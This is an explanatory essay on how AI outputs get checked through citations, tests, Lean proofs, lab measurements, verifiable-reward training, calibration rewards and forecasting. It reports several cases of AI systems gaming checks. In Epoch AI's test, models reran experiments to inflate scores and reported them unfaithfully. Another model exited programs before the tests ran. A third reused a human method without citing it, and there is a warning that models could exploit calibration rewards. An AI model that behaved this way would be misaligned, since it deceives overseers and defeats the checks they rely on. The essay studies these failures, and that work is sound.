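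To measure this, Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent collect evidence from the cited pages for each conclusion and another collect evidence against it. A model then rated how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions rated 3 or higher was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These October 2026 results cover much newer models than Onweller and colleagues tested, but comparing the two studies doesn't show whether citations have improved, because Singha Roy and colleagues measured overstatement across many sources.

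GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and presumably relied on extracts from the search results for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues found that working with the full documents can reduce overstatement. But Luna overstated less than most of the other systems, so unopened pages cannot be the main reason the systems differ in how much they overstate.

An answer that cites its source accurately still repeats the source's errors. A model searching carefully would look for recipe sites that had tested the oven temperature themselves, but it would also be relying on the sites' claims that they had done so.

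### Running a program

When a model writes code, the software around it can run the code and return the output, which doesn't depend on anyone's description of what the code does. But suppose a model writes a function that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function gives the right answer for all 199 years from 1901 to 2099, so a tester could try dozens of familiar years without finding the mistake. It fails for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. A model that left out the exception for century years might also leave those years out of any tests it wrote.

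A proof can cover the cases that tests leave out. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk about the software he created, gives the example of zlib, a library for compressing data. An AI model translated zlib into Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The translation passed the test suite, and the model then proved that

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for all data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, at every compression level. No set of tests could have established this, since there are about 10²⁴¹ possible files of just 100 bytes.

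The theorem leaves out part of what a user wants from zlib. Two programs that returned the data unchanged would also satisfy it without compressing anything. A single test that compared file sizes would expose them. A proof can cover inputs that tests miss, but tests can still catch an omission in the formal statement.

Neither method checks whether the code's factual assumptions are true. A program for a smart oven could pass every test and heat the oven to exactly 450°F when the cake needs 350°F.

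### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians who use Lean, which dates from 2013, rewrite, or formalise, their theorems and proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small central program, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits Lean with reducing the need for repeated checking by hand and letting people who have never met work on the same proof.

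Writing a proof in Lean exposes details that people skip. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example from a well-known proof about randomised algorithms. One step requires nᵏ · 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is fixed. This is true for long inputs, but with k = 2 it fails when n is 2, 3 or 4, so a formal proof has to treat short inputs separately. Lean also requires proofs of statements that experts consider too obvious to mention, and these can take more work than the difficult part of the argument.

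The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much such a check can establish. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three items in every pair of brackets. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of values to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for the problem needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some number c greater than 0. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis.

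OpenAI's AI-generated proof gives an algorithm for which, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, the number of steps is at most

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

where m is the number of bracketed groups and O hides constant factors. The first part grows much more slowly than the second. To refute the hypothesis, the exponent in the second part has to fall below cn for every c, however small, once n is large enough. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n). With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, this ratio is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and about 0.06 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It falls towards zero very slowly, but it does fall, so no c survives.

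Running the algorithm could not have revealed this. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the stated bound amounts to trying every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Only a proof could establish the difference between the new algorithm and the old method, because the two would look the same on any input a computer could hold.

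OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper. Szeider read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a bound still low enough to refute the hypothesis. The refutation therefore has a machine-checked proof, but the paper's exact bound depends on the written argument.

Lean could not have made that comparison. If someone had defined "number of steps" so that every algorithm took zero steps, Lean would have accepted a one-line refutation of the hypothesis, because the proof would have followed from the definition. Somebody has to read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, also with a Lean proof, and acknowledges in its paper that AI models compared the formal proof with the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH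 Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) criticises this. The criticism applies only to the comparison, because Lean checked the steps of the formal proof regardless of who wrote it.

A proof checker can also contain a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a sequence of numbers, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced it with AI help, and it exploited an error in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which anyone could have derived any theorem. The developers released a fix within an hour of the report. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a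 single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a separate bug in nanoda. Running a second checker makes it very unlikely that an invalid proof will be accepted by accident, but it offers less protection against a proof designed to fool both.

### Measuring something

Measurement is the only one of the four checks that compares an answer directly with physical reality, because an instrument's reading depends on the state of whatever it measures.

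An automated laboratory can carry out the whole loop. At A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software trained on published recipes proposes how to make a new inorganic compound. Robots mix the powders and heat them in a furnace, and an instrument then measures how the product scatters X-rays. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ for which

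nλ = 2d · sin θ,

where n is a whole number. Each crystal therefore produces its own pattern of peaks. If the expected peaks are missing, the software changes the recipe and tries again.

In 2023 A-Lab's team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. One common problem was that the predicted crystals gave each element its own positions, whereas in real materials two elements often share positions at random. A known material of that kind can produce nearly the same X-ray peaks as the predicted one. The software had matched real peaks to the wrong crystals.

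The mistake came to light because the measurements were available for other people to interpret. They could also have made the compounds again.

### From the result to the report

A model can run a sound experiment and still mislead people about it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a better post-training method. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time. They could train real networks and measure the results, but had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recently published human method that neither model had encountered.

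Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain at best, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models then reran nearly identical experiments and reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked.

Such reruns work because training results vary by chance. Suppose a method leaves the average score unchanged, and individual scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average. Reporting only that run would make the method seem to improve the score, even though the score was really measured.

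Both models' records show they had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the network that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the scores, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The experiments had produced evidence that the methods did little, but both write-ups omitted it.

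Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, without citing its source. Epoch AI's researchers found these problems by checking the models' code and records, which took time that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

### Whether the network checks or the system does

One can describe the network as doing no checking in any of these arrangements. Lean's kernel checks the proof and the thermometer measures the oven's temperature, while the network turns one text into another. It would process a forged reading in the same way. On this view, a thermometer gives the model more up-to-date text but doesn't connect it any more closely to the oven.

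But people rely on instruments too. A cook who reads 180°C on a thermometer has checked the oven's temperature, even though the thermometer is outside the cook's brain and could be faulty. If the cook counts as having checked, it seems arbitrary to say that a system hasn't just because its thermometer is outside the network. Marchal and colleagues take a similar view of AI agents. Following reliabilism, they hold that a system's outputs can be justified even if the system doesn't understand them, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

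Nozick's sensitivity condition gives a way to test this, by asking whether the answer would change if the oven were cold. For it to change, the network has to request a reading, the thermometer has to be right, and the answer has to follow the reading. If these happened independently 95%, 99% and 80% of the time, all three would happen in only about 75% of cases (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80). Even a perfect thermometer would raise that only to 76%. In Epoch AI's test, the last step was the weak point, because the models had good measurements but did not report them faithfully.

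The first step can fail because the network usually decides when to use a tool. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago may answer without looking up his birthplace, and Cheang and colleagues found that internal signals are poor at flagging this kind of error. Developers can instead make the check compulsory. For example, the surrounding software could publish only theorems that Lean has accepted, or insert a fresh thermometer reading before every answer about the oven.

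Some designs give the language model a smaller role. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a separate program that controls a robot, tracks the objects around it and consults a language model for general knowledge or help with a person's wording. The model might supply a recipe for scrambled eggs and break it into short commands, but the separate program would have to find the eggs and the pan. The paper presents a plan rather than test results. In such a system, it would be natural to describe this program as checking the kitchen and the language model as one of its sources.

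The evidence favours judging the network and its tools as a whole when deciding whether to trust a particular answer. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is proved, even if the network that wrote the proof cannot guarantee its own reasoning. The network's limits matter again when the tools are removed, because a measurement such as a reading of 180°C does not change the network's weights unless developers use such results in training.

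## Training on outcomes that have been checked

Developers can turn the result of a check into a reward and train the network on it, so that the check has a lasting effect on the weights. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it produced much of networks' recent progress in mathematics and programming. A common version has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
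2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The checker may be a proof checker, a set of program tests or a comparison with a stored answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

If the model writes G answers y₁, …, y_G to question x, with rewards r₁, …, r_G and average reward r̄, the change in the weights w is

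Δw = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x).

Here ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of answer yᵢ fastest, and η sets the step size. Practical versions add refinements, such as a limit on how much one update can change the model.

Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and gives 398, 408, 418 and 428 a probability of 25% each. It writes four answers, one of each. Only 408 is correct, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The correct answer gets a push of 0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. In a toy model with one adjustable score per answer, where probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, a step with η = 1 raises 408 to 30% and lowers the others to about 23% each. If all four answers had been wrong, every push would have been zero and the model would not have changed.

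After the update, the network is more likely to write 408, but the update doesn't record that a checker accepted that answer. Training on many web pages that contain "17 × 24 = 408" could have raised the same probability. The developers' logs may show which answers passed, but the network can't use them unless someone gives it access.

The reward also applies to the whole text, including steps that nobody checked. To compute 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 4 is 58, then add them to get 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer passes. The update then makes the false steps more likely too. Over many questions, such steps would usually lead to wrong answers, so training would discourage them. Still, a passing answer does not show that every step leading to it is true.

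### How far the gains carry over

Most claims people ask about have no automatic checker, so it matters whether training on checkable questions also improves answers to other questions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy on new HotpotQA questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but average accuracy on six other sets, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense, rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%. The checker accepted only exact matches with the stored answer, so part of the gain on HotpotQA may have come from learning how to phrase answers.

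Training on 15,000 mathematics problems carried over somewhat better. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9% in mathematics and from 47.8% to 52.5% on five sets of other questions. In both cases, most of the improvement was on questions similar to those the checker had scored. These results come from one small model trained on one kind of task at a time, so they are weak evidence about much larger models trained on many kinds of task at once.

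### Passing the check without doing the task

A reward reinforces any output that passes the check, even if it isn't what the developers wanted. The faulty leap-year function, for example, would pass any tests that left out century years, so training would reinforce it as much as it would a correct function.

Models can also learn to get around the tests, which weakens the link between reward and reality. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, while training on programming tasks, learned to make programs exit before the tests had run. The checker counted this as success, whether or not the program worked. In the reruns that Epoch AI found in 2026, models similarly got better scores without improving their methods.

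### Rewarding honest confidence

A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing for the same reason that Kalai and colleagues gave for benchmarks. Damani and colleagues measured how this reward affected the confidence their model stated, and compared it with a reward that also scored confidence.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
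|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that also scores confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training improved calibration on HotpotQA but worsened it on the other sets. Both results could arise if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer, because its calibration error would then equal its share of wrong answers. After ordinary training, that share was 37.0% on HotpotQA and 46.1% on the other sets, which matches the measured errors of 0.37 and 0.46. The model's confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50 in both cases). The better calibration on HotpotQA seems to reflect only that the model was right more often.

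The alternative reward subtracts a penalty called the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

R = a − (q − a)².

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence loses 1. With 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to

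p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. This leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. The reward therefore favours both accuracy and honest confidence. A model guessing a stranger's birthday can still give a date, but it should state a confidence of 1/365.

The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can score better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an 80% chance of being right, given with 80% confidence, loses 0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence loses nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models could use this strategy to exploit earlier methods that rewarded only calibration. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining brings back the problem,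 even when a correct answer earns a point. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, then scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. In mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 with ordinary training to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy. *RL-ARC* (October 2026), a follow-up, also subtracts the Brier score from a reward for correctness.

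Most of the improvement came from the new reward itself, not from the analysis of uncertainty that models trained with it also wrote before stating a confidence level. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Even so, an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Its calibration on HotpotQA was excellent, but its AUROC was 0.69, so many wrong answers had higher stated confidence than right ones. The confidence is also relative to the checker's stored answers, so a stated 80% means that about 80% of such answers match them. If the stored answers repeated a popular error, the same training would reward the model for being confident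 in it.

### Training only on validated data

Another approach is to check the data before training, so that the network never learns from an unchecked claim. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho et al., 2026) takes this approach to a narrow engineering problem: how the rotating shafts that transmit power in machines bend under load and whether they will fail. Its model, Mini-Enedina, has only 37.5 million weights and was trained on no general text.

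They generated 60,000 problems in Portuguese, 20,000 each on bending, stress and metal fatigue, and solved them with software based on Timoshenko beam theory. Unlike simpler theories, it accounts for shear, which tilts a beam's cross-sections so that they are no longer at right angles to its axis. Each example included the program that solved the problem and the numerical results. Examples entered the training data only if they passed several checks, including comparison with exact mathematical solutions where these exist.

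On 6,000 new problems, the model's perplexity was about 1.08, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 93%. All its answers had the required structure and passed an automated check of their numbers. But much of each answer was standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict, and Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity was probably higher on the informative parts. In the longest type of problem, 15% of the answers did not end correctly.

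The main benefit of training on checked outcomes is that people know where all the training data came from. The network doesn't have to distinguish checked claims from hearsay, because the data contains no hearsay. Its answers are still unchecked predictions, and Kalai and colleagues' theorem shows that error-free data alone does not prevent errors. But loads and deflections, unlike birthdays, follow equations that a network can learn, so the network is more likely to be right about a new case. Its answers also include code that an engineer can run.

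The software checked solutions against the theory and basic physical laws, but nobody tested a physical shaft for each example. If the theory left out something that matters in a real machine, the training data would leave it out too, and so would what the model learned. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, and no engineer assessed the answers. Leitão Filho and colleagues also did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, so the experiment doesn't show that excluding other text helped. Since reliable software had already solved every training problem, it's also unclear when someone would prefer the network's prediction to the software's result.

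The model can do almost nothing else. When asked about history, literature or general physics, it repeated tokens and produced no coherent answer. Its makers regard this as safer than a plausible falsehood, because a user can see at once that something is wrong. A question just outside its field might be more dangerous. If asked about a shaft made of an unsuitable material, the model might give convincing but wrong numbers in its usual format. The reported tests did not cover such cases. Most subjects also could not supply this kind of data. No solver can generate verified accounts of the French Revolution, and a model limited to claims that can be rechecked automatically would lose most of what people learn from testimony.

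### Forecasting events after training

Forecasting tests a model on questions that have no known answer yet. If someone asks in May who will win an election in August, the result is not in the training data or on any web page. The election result later determines whether the forecast was good, regardless of what most people had written.

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. It was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places about two weeks before the end. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete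 with the best human forecasters.

Metaculus also runs a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the difference in score is

100 · ln(p_pro / p_bot),

where p_pro and p_bot are the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. That corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.13% when the bots gave it 50%. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20.03 points, which corresponds to 61% against 50%.

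The tie applies to teams of selected bots. When Wilson ranked the participants individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

These results are strong evidence that the systems' outputs can track events in the world, including events that no text had described when the systems made their forecasts. Calibration alone would not show this. In the spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions turned out "no", so a program that gave "no" a probability of 67% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. To match professionals, a forecaster has to generally give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

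The scores don't show how the systems make their forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that most of these systems are a general language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Such a system might combine news reports, rely on how often similar events happened in the past, or reason about causes. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. The bot with the usual news service scored higher than one that did no research, but their margins of error overlapped. The comparison also doesn't show how much of a forecast came from fresh reports and how much from the model's weights.

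A system may also track the world by following other people's judgments. ForecastBench, another test, includes questions from prediction markets, where traders' bets set a price that works as a probability. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of prediction. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, replied that, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August had beaten the market price they received with the question. The superforecasters' median had not beaten it either.

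A forecaster that copied the market price would score well because traders had already gathered the relevant information. Its output would depend on events in the world only through the traders. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to markets must move with them, even when they overreact to news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but researchers could test the objection by withholding the prices. The objection is weaker against the comparison with professionals on Metaculus, where the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

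Some forecasts can't be fully checked even afterwards. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander asks whether AI systems can make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one election result happens, so no one can compare the market after a victory with the market after a defeat. A good record on ordinary questions gives some reason to trust a system's conditional forecasts, but a system could achieve the same record by learning which events tend to occur together, without knowing which of them cause the others.
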